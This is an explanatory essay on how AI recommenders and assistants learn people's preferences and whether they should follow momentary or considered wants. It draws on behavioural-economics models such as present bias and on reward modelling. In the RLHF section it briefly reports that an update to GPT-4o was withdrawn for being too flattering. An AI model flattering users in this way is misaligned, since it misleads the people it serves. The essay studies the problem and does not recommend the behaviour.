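# Should AI systems track people's momentary preferences or their more stable ones?

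## Momentary, stable and considered preferences, and how AI systems learn them

Many AI systems learn from what people choose, click on and approve of. A video service bases its recommendations on what viewers have watched. Developers train a chatbot on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and an assistant may keep notes on its user's tastes and apply them weeks later. All of this evidence records people's preferences at particular moments, and those preferences can change, either briefly or for good. Designers therefore have to decide how much to rely on what a person wants now and how much on longer-term evidence of what that person values.

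*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that contains most of the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule an adult about her own dinner or do what she asked it in advance not to do. The conflict arises because Alice's first request was meant to cover situations like the one in which she made her second. Someone who switches from coffee to tea presents no such problem, because coffee drinkers don't usually ask anyone to stop them from ordering tea.

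### Recency, persistence and endorsement

The terms "short-term" and "long-term" blur several distinctions in Alice's case. A *momentary preference* is what a person wants, chooses or approves of in the mood and setting of one moment. A *stable preference* persists across times and settings, whether or not the person approves of having it. A *considered preference* is one the person endorses after informed reflection, and it can be old or new. Alice's original instruction was also a *standing goal*, an aim or instruction that a person gives in advance to govern later choices. Standing goals are often considered, but not always, since people also make resolutions in a fright after a bad blood test.

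How recent a preference is, how long it lasts and whether the person endorses it can vary almost independently.

| Case | Recent? | Lasting? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker's craving for cigarettes | No | Yes | No |
| A convert's new religious value | Yes | Too early to tell | Yes |
| A wish to skip the gym and sit in the sun | Yes | No | Often |
| A wish to send an angry message | Yes | No | Rarely |

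A system that looked for the most durable pattern in the smoker's behaviour would find the craving and satisfy it. If it always followed the newest evidence instead, it would serve the convert well but the person with the angry message badly.

Alice's request for fast food fits several of these rows. She may be tired and hungry, in which case she will regret the order tomorrow. Her doctor may have told her that she no longer needs the diet, in which case the request expresses a new considered preference. Or she may have wanted fast food every evening for years, and gave the original instruction because she knew this. The assistant has only her two messages to go on, and they are the same in all three cases.

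Ordinary preferences change often enough for this to matter. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share rises to about 70% if a one-point movement counts as a change. The participants were an unusual group, nearly all under 40 and most of them working in data annotation or AI training. The scale ran from dislike to liking, or from unimportant to important, so the ratings measure what people wanted but not whether they approved of wanting it.

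Persistent interests are also common. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, analysed 1,554 sustained histories of a user's interest in a category and found that the user kept coming back to the category in 77% of them. Some of the remaining interests faded. Others came in bursts, and a burst can be a passing need or the start of a permanent interest. The 77% figure is skewed towards stability because the analysis covered only interests that had already lasted a while.

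### How feedback becomes behaviour

A recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video, usually learns from *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time and session length. For example, the social network X says its "For You" feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A neural network then predicts the probabilities that the user will engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version that X published in January 2026 relies on such predictions instead of hand-engineered features.

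Suppose a feed's ranking system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. The scores are the same even if most of the replies are furious. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained over many steps generally treat engagement at each step as the reward for that step. Every click therefore counts as an evaluation made in whatever state of mind the person was in when they clicked.

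Chatbots learn people's preferences mainly from comparisons between answers. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers and use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores an output by how much people would probably prefer it. They then have the language model produce new answers and score these with the reward model instead of asking people to judge them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

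*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from human comparisons could work at scale, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A snap judgment of a backflip is probably as good as a slow one, but this is much less clear for advice, tone and honesty, which people now judge in the same format. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering.

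The people who judge an AI system's answers are often not the people who will use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that paid annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide training. A project manager or client often decides which values those annotators should put first. Companies also collect feedback from users by showing them two answers side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

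### The Bradley–Terry formula

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a hidden positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge picks *a* over *b* is *a*'s share of the total:

P(a preferred to b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. So developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a) then gives the form in general use:

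P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose a user asks what to have for dinner. Answer *a* suggests a salad and scores 2, while answer *b* suggests a burger and scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick the salad answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

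Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the salad, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks the burger, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected option, so it is also larger when the person picks the burger (0.73, against 0.27 for the salad).

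This formula doesn't include the date of a choice. Suppose Alice makes ten such comparisons in January, when she is keeping to her diet, and picks the salad nine times. In June she makes ten more and picks the burger nine times. A model fitted only to the January choices scores the salad higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A model fitted only to the June choices scores the burger higher by the same amount. A model fitted to all twenty choices scores them equally and predicts an even split, as it would for someone who had tossed a coin over every meal all year, although Alice was not indifferent in either month.

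Uneven data makes this worse. With thirty comparisons from January and ten from June, and the same monthly rates of choosing the salad, the salad wins 28 times out of 40. The fitted model then predicts that Alice will choose the salad 70% of the time, which implies a mild, steady liking she never had. The 70% depends on when the developer collected the data.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) write in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard methods assume preferences do not change over time, so real changes in a dataset "appear as label noise". Lambert traces this assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning, where a given action in a given situation earns a fixed reward. Christiano and colleagues' version makes it even easier to treat a change of mind as noise, because it assumes a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

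A good deal of the inconsistency in such data is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons they had made three days earlier, using the same questions and pairs of answers. They preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is very small, but it seems unlikely that many of the participants had revised their values in three days. Treating a reversal as noise will often be right, but the standard formula treats every reversal that way.

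The obvious repair is to add the date. Son and colleagues use a version in which the score depends on the time *t* as well as on the prompt *x* and the answer:

P(a preferred to b, given x and t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

This can represent a change in Alice's preferences, such as from salad in January to burgers in June. Comparing her scores across many values of *t* would also give some idea of which preferences last. But adding dates to her choices can't show which preferences she endorses, because a choice between a salad and a burger doesn't contain that information. To learn that, someone has to ask her or find other evidence.

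### What an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory can hold information that a bare comparison leaves out, including Alice's instruction in her own words. Usually, software stores facts from past conversations, selects the entries that look relevant to a new request, and gives them to the language model along with the request. The model's weights don't need to change.

How the store works then determines what happens to an old preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) compares two designs on a simulated user whose tastes change over a series of tasks. One design maintains a running summary. It removed the user's abandoned taste for spicy food and kept her standing limit on delivery times, even when the current task had nothing to do with delivery. The other design retrieves the stored passages that most resemble the current request and cannot demote outdated ones. A request for a burger might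 therefore retrieve either Alice's health instruction or the record of her last burger order.

Even a correct memory may not belong in the answer, and *PairPref* (2026) sets out to test this problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a study in which 87 people compared answers written with and without access to their own stored details. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used memory in 39% of comparisons and the one without it in 42%, and called the rest about even. When the model was told to work in personal details wherever it could, they preferred the answer that used memory in 35% of comparisons and the one without it in 49%.

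Assistants also hold on to preferences for too long. Li and colleagues wrote simulated histories in which a user mentions a life event that changes what they want but doesn't state the new preference. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and now wants direct answers. On multiple-choice questions, all 25 models in the main test picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, though the difference was modest on average (29% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%). Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate abilities.

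For conversational style, "what the user wants now" is surely the right target. But that test defines a correct answer in a way that makes the reward depend only on the user's current state. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea more bluntly in one grading rubric, which treats the newer preference as correct and the older one as outdated. Under either rule, Alice gets her fast food, and her earlier instruction counts at most as a clue to what she feels like eating tonight. That may be the right result, but it follows from a scoring rule the test designers chose, and Alice had asked for a different rule.

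The first question is how to estimate what a person wants from evidence that is noisy, undated and mostly momentary. The second is which of that person's wants should govern when they conflict. Carroll and colleagues, who build a formal model of changing preferences, insist that this second question is a normative choice. A complete hourly record of everything Alice has ever wanted would answer the first question, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether to place the order. If it followed a firm rule that considered preferences always win, it would still have to work out, from one message at dinner time, whether she had thought about the order.

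## Why people's choices change from one moment to the next

A person's choice may contradict an earlier one for at least five reasons. They may give extra weight to whatever is available immediately. They may have made the earlier choice in a different state, such as after a large lunch, and misjudged what they would want when hungry. The wording or format of the question may have influenced their answer. They may have been nearly indifferent, or not paying attention. Or they may have learned something and now want something else. A log of choices can look the same in all five cases, but the right response depends on the cause. For example, averaging over many choices reduces random error, but if a bias pushes every choice the same way, averaging only makes the system more confident in the biased answer.

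### Present bias

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person reverses an earlier plan when its moment comes. Economists usually describe it with the quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, model. If u₀ is the benefit or cost a person experiences now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later periods, the person values the whole sequence as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience, which builds up steadily with delay. The factor β applies once, to everything that isn't happening now. A β of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean a stronger bias.

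Take a β of 0.7 and, for simplicity, a δ of 1. Suppose a fast-food dinner would give Alice 10 units of pleasure on the evening she eats it and cost her 12 units in health later on. A week ahead, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so β shrinks both:

0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 7 − 8.4 = −1.4

She declines. On the evening itself, the pleasure counts in full and only the cost shrinks:

10 − 0.7 × 12 = 10 − 8.4 = +1.6

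She orders the food, although she expects the same pleasure and harm as she did a week earlier. Ordinary impatience alone can't cause this reversal. When β is 1, a week's delay multiplies the value of the whole dinner by a single factor, which can't turn a bad option into a good one.

The model also implies that many temptations cause no reversal. With β at 0.7, Alice abandons her plan for a pleasure of 10 only if the later harm is between 10 and about 14.3 (10 divided by 0.7). Below that range she would plan to order the food anyway, and above it she refuses even when the menu is in front of her.

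Laibson (2018) applies the same model to unpleasant work. Suppose that an effort of *e* causes discomfort of e²/2 while a person is working and brings a benefit of *e* later. The best plan in advance is an effort of 1, but when the time comes the best choice is β, or 0.7 in this example, so the person does some of the work but less than they planned. Economists call people who foresee this sophisticated and people who don't naive. A naive smoker's promise to quit next week is a poor forecast of what they will do, but it may still be an accurate record of what they plan.

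Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, looked for reversals of this kind among 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. When they returned with the full selection, they claimed to have no record of the earlier choices and invited people to take whatever they liked. About half of the participants had chosen an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 83% took one on the day. Roughly 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Random error would have produced more switches to fruit. A change in hunger can't fully explain the result either, because among the 50 participants who made both choices just after lunch, the unhealthy share still rose from 26%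 to about 70%.

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) found a similar pattern with films. People chose from 24 films, including lighter ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and more demanding ones such as *Schindler's List*. For viewing that night, 66% picked a lighter film, compared with 37% for viewing a week later and 29% for viewing two weeks later.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether this happens outside experiments, using four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Its 4,474 customers on the most popular plan could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, so they chose films to watch later when they added to their queue, and a film to watch now when they picked from the discs at home. Separate volunteers had rated films by how much people feel they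 *should* watch them and how much they *want* to, and the researchers extended these scores to the rest of the catalogue.

Customers returned two consecutive rentals in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the more worthy film came first, and 11.3% of the time when it came second. The results also imply that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Both findings fit present bias, but the effect is small. Customers reversed the order 11.3% of the time even when present bias should have discouraged it, so most of the reversals must have had other causes. Milkman and colleagues point out that they probably underestimate the effect, because some customers had watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, a recommender that assumed people neglect documentaries only because they lack self-control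 would usually be wrong.

The strength of present bias also depends on what people are choosing. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, pooled 86 studies. It estimated β at 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias for effort falls between the bias for money and the bias for rewards people consume. Alice would keep to her plan with the money figure (10 − 0.938 × 12 = −1.3) but order the food with the figure for other rewards (10 − 0.75 × 12 = +1).

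The contrast between money and other rewards is somewhat uncertain. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) analysed 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and the contrast weakened after a correction for selective reporting. *How Soon is Now?* notes that many experimenters delayed even the earliest payment slightly, to make early and late payments equally convenient, but a participant may already think of money that arrives this evening as future money. Imai and colleagues find that the length of this delay influences the results of studies that use money.

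Some experiments find a strong bias for money too. In Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (2022), participants took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. Still, the larger bias that other studies find for non-monetary rewards is probably the better guide to recommenders and assistants, since people mostly use them to get things they consume, such as videos and meals.

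Collecting more choices of the same kind won't correct for present bias. A system that recorded only what the Amsterdam employees took on the day would conclude that 83% of them wanted unhealthy snacks, and more snack days would strengthen that conclusion. The figure would accurately predict what people take when they are offered a snack on the spot, but it would be a poor guide to what they would order for next week, and an average of the two figures would describe neither situation. The system therefore needs to record how far ahead each person was choosing. It should treat a weekly grocery order separately from a takeaway order at eight in the evening.

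### Predicting wants in another state

Choosing in advance also has a weakness, because people have to predict what they will want and their current state influences the prediction. Economists call this *projection bias*, and Read and van Leeuwen call it an "intrapersonal empathy gap". The Amsterdam experiment tested for it by varying the time of day when people chose. For snacks to be delivered in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, 56% of people who chose after lunch asked for something unhealthy, compared with 78% of those who chose while hungry. For snacks to be delivered after lunch, the figures were 26% and just over 40%. People did allow for how hungry they would be, but their present hunger still affected a choice about food they wouldn't eat for a week.

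Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin give a simple formula for this in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003):

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

An α of 0 means the person predicts perfectly, and an α of 1 means they assume they will always feel as they do now. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to someone when they are hungry and 3 after lunch, while an apple is worth 4 in both states. With an α of 0.4, the hungry person predicts that a bar after next week's lunch will be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5. They order the bar, and when it arrives they would rather have the apple. In the Amsterdam data, future hunger moved the advance choices by about 32 percentage points and present hunger by about 19. That suggests an α of roughly 0.37, or 19 / (32 + 19), although the experiment was too small to establish which effect was larger.

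Curiosity can mislead people in the same way. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues in which participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had already tried it, because they underestimated how much they would want to know the answers.

Projection bias is a mistaken forecast of what one will want, whereas present bias can affect even people who know what they will want. One group in Amsterdam made both choices while hungry, so they could judge their future appetite from their current one. Their unhealthy choices still rose from 78% to about 92%. Read and van Leeuwen compare such people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers feel the craving as they make the promise, and they ask their future selves for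 restraint they won't show now.

An assistant can't assume that an instruction is sound because its user gave it in advance. If Alice bans fast food forever just after an enormous lunch, she may be underestimating how much she will want it later. A longer record of her choices helps, because the errors she makes when hungry and when full partly cancel out, but only if the record covers both states fairly. If she opens a food app only when hungry, even a long and consistent history will only show what she chooses when hungry. The assistant would learn more from checking whether she repeats her instruction at different times of day.

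### Answers that depend on the question

Two ways of asking what a person prefers can produce opposite answers. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 15% chance of $60, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when offered a choice between two like these, yet put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported this in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet, and the opposite reversal was rare.

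People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The economists Grether and Plott suspected that careless experiments or imaginary stakes caused these reversals. They repeated the test with real money and tighter controls for *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and the reversals persisted. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people construct their preference as they answer, and the task affects the result.

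People's choices also depend on how many they make at once. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) reports that people who choose several items together for later use pick more variety than people who choose each item just before using it. This complicates the film study above, because someone who chooses three films at once may include *Schindler's List* partly for variety. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman expected both effects and found both. They end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

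Researchers disagree about whether any true preference lies beneath such answers, but developers have a practical problem either way, because the way they ask a question can affect the answer. An app that asks people on Sunday to choose seven dinners will probably get more variety, and more salads, than one that asks every evening. A chatbot developer who asks people to score answers one at a time may get a different ranking from one who asks them to compare answers in pairs. To detect the problem, the developer has to ask in a second format and check whether the ranking changes. Repeating the question in the same format isn't enough, because people's answers may be perfectly consistent within each format. If the ranking does change, a reward model trained on the answers has learned effects of the question format as well as something about the people who answered.

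### Random error

The Bradley–Terry model implies that even a person with fixed preferences will sometimes answer the same question differently. If a person picks one option with probability *p* each time, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For the salad and the burger, which are one point apart, that is about 39%. If they were three points apart, the person would pick the salad 95% of the time, and two answers would differ only 9% of the time. Frequent reversals on close questions are therefore not evidence that a person's preferences have changed.

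Moral judgments also vary in this way. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who answered a scenario ten times by tossing a coin would do so about 38% of the time.

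At the upper end, a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, so two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. In the small test described earlier, people reversed their judgments of chatbot answers at the same rate after three days. The kidney decisions were only hypothetical, but people seem to be no more consistent in choosing who should live than in judging chatbot answers.

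Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable on scenarios that a participant's other answers suggested were difficult for them, and among people who took longer to answer or weighed more factors. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise, since it is related to how people think. But the link with difficulty only weakly supports this conclusion, because fixed preferences with random error would produce it too. When someone scores two patients nearly equally, the choice is difficult, and a small random error will often change the answer.

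When choices vary because of random error, the remedy is to collect more answers and average them, as standard reward models do. Giving extra weight to the latest answer would make the estimate less accurate, since that answer is no more informative than an earlier one.

### Learning and habit

Preferences also change because of what people experience. The clearest experimental evidence concerns phone use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which they used a phone app to measure the screen time of about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour that members cut from their use of social media, browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, people in this group still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Since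 they were no longer being paid, the period of lower use had apparently made them want the apps less, an effect economists call *habit formation*.

The experiment also measured how far people's use exceeds what they would choose for themselves. The researchers let another group set daily limits for each app, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The researchers observed the 16% drop directly, but the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. They also guided participants through setting their limits, and think that simply offering the feature would have reduced use less. The participants had responded to Facebook ads and were not representative of American adults, but reweighting the sample to match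 the population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

People varied widely around the 48-minute average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. If a recommender's designers assumed that everyone wanted to watch a third less, they would be wrong about many users. Habits also aren't necessarily harmful. Someone may watch more chess videos each month because they are getting better at chess.

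Present bias and habit can also work together. If present bias leads someone to watch for an extra hour tonight, habit formation will make them want to watch more tomorrow. After a few months the stronger appetite is a stable preference, and a system that checked only whether it had lasted would accept it as genuine. It is genuine in the sense that the person really does want to watch more, but it grew out of evenings they had planned to spend differently. People may not foresee this. The original 2022 article on the experiment reports that they pay too little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

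When people have really changed, a system should give their older choices less weight. The kidney study suggests that some participants did change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models for two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Among participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed. Neural networks trained on individual participants had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both respects.

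Other participants relied on fewer factors from one session to the next. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their early, careful answers are the better evidence. Or practice may have shown them what they thought was important, in which case a system should prefer their later answers. Even with several sessions per person, Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices which explanation was right, and they argue that developers need to collect people's reasons as well. A participant who decided it was unfair to count a patient's drinking would leave the same record as one who had stopped reading that line.

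## What clicks and viewing time reveal about what people want

Recommender systems have the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since they record in great detail what people do but rarely why they do it. Their designers usually rely on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

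### A session under two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues model a session as a series of items, such as videos or posts. Two systems share control of the user's behaviour. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app and when to leave. The model has four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
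- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to a user who still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.

Suppose that *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. After each item there is a 10% chance that the user has had enough, so on average they want 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 items. Each of these is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, which makes a gain of 5. After that, items are worth nothing to the user but still cost 1 each in lost time. The user can only leave when an item fails to appeal to system 1, so they watch another p / (1 − p) items on average. In general:

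average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

| *p* | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, engagement goes up by eight items and the user goes from gaining 4 to losing 4.

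A user who foresees this loss won't open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 predicts correctly, so in their model the net value never falls below zero, the value of staying away. If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would grow to 15 items, and then the user would abruptly quit. Engagement therefore peaks at the point where the user gains nothing. Only people who underestimate how long they will stay suffer the loss of 4. Such people probably exist, since participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment were partly unaware of their self-control problems. They would also have the longest sessions, so a platform that judged satisfaction by session length would count them among its most satisfied users.

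The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe only how long they stay, not what they gain. An average session of 15 items could come from the third row of the table, where the user gains nothing, or from content with no moreishness and a *q* of about 0.93, where the user wanted all 15 items and gained 7.5. Short sessions are ambiguous too, because a user may be bored or may be leaving early to steer the algorithm, a strategy that *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses.

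### When more engagement means more welfare

If *p* is zero and the items are equally valuable, longer sessions do mean happier users, because people stay only while they want more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this remains roughly true as long as no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for users' welfare only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos might do the latter when one short video would have been enough. With *p* at zero, raising *q* to 0.95 and cutting *v* to 1.1 doubles the session to 20 items but reduces the gain from 5 to 2.

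Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what grabs their attention may also be what they enjoy most. If an item's average value rises with its moreishness *p*, so that v = 1.5 + *p*, the user is best off when *p* is about 0.68. They watch about 12 items and gain 9.7, nearly twice as much as they would with no moreishness. Sessions are longest, at 24 items, when *p* is about 0.93, but by then the gain has fallen to zero. Session length and gain therefore rise together until *p* reaches about 0.68, after which sessions keep getting longer while the gain falls, and session lengths alone don't show where this change happens.

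A platform can use other evidence to look for the turning point. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. The platform can also insert a break into the feed. If many people leave as soon as they reach the break, they had probably stopped wanting more some time earlier. Another warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people visit.

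### Why behaviour can't separate wants from biases

These tests work only if the designer is right about what a break does to people, or what a survey answer means. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could make any reward function fit by pairing it with a suitable planner.

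Suppose Alice always orders a burger. She may want burgers and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate burgers and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing in particular and order burgers by reflex. All three accounts predict the same orders, so further orders can't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account doesn't help the observer. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Turning the first account of Alice into the second only takes a minus sign in front of her wants and another in front of her planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. A realistic account would be longer than either, because it would have to specify how much she cares about her health, how strongly hunger affects her and how much worse she is at resisting on Fridays. A preference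 for simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts. The claim that realistic accounts are long rests on informal argument, but it is plausible given how many biases psychologists have found and how much their strength varies.

People still judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These let us dismiss the idea that Alice hates burgers and always acts against herself. They are less help in deciding whether three hours of late-night videos were a lapse or a treat, since reasonable people disagree about that. Kleinberg and colleagues assume an answer when they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Asking Alice doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the observer still has to assume something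 about how honest she is and how well she knows herself.

### What a model of the bias adds

An observer who assumes people have a particular bias can learn more from the same choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for present bias, both in people who foresee their own bias and in people who don't. It works backwards from a person's choices to the combinations of wants and biases that would make those choices likely.

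Their examples take place on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one, a person takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. The program infers that the person either acts very randomly or slightly preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

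In another test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and on a third reached the café by a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as random error. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. Neither figure is far above 50%, but a simple count of the choices would have favoured doughnuts by two to one. The detour explains the difference, because it suggests that the person expected to give in if they walked past the shop.

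Even a system that assumes the right kind of bias may be unable to tell what people want from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people's preferences are inconsistent over time, their behaviour generally fits several sets of wants, which can call for different actions. The assumed bias will also never be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) warns that such errors may systematically distort the preferences a system infers.

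Combining clicks with ratings gives the observer more to work with. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that each item has two values for a given user. Its *enrichment* is the value the user really wants to get, and its *temptation* is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

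Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people are more reflective when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose λ, the weight on enrichment, is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, with the remaining weight on temptation. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a cat video has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. The cat video has the higher choice score, 6.5 to 3.5, and the documentary has the higher rating, also 6.5 to 3.5. Because the two scores mix the same two values in different proportions, a platform that knew the weights could work out both values. For the documentary, enrichment is (3 × 6.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 8. If people rated as impulsively as they clicked, the two scores would be identical and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation.

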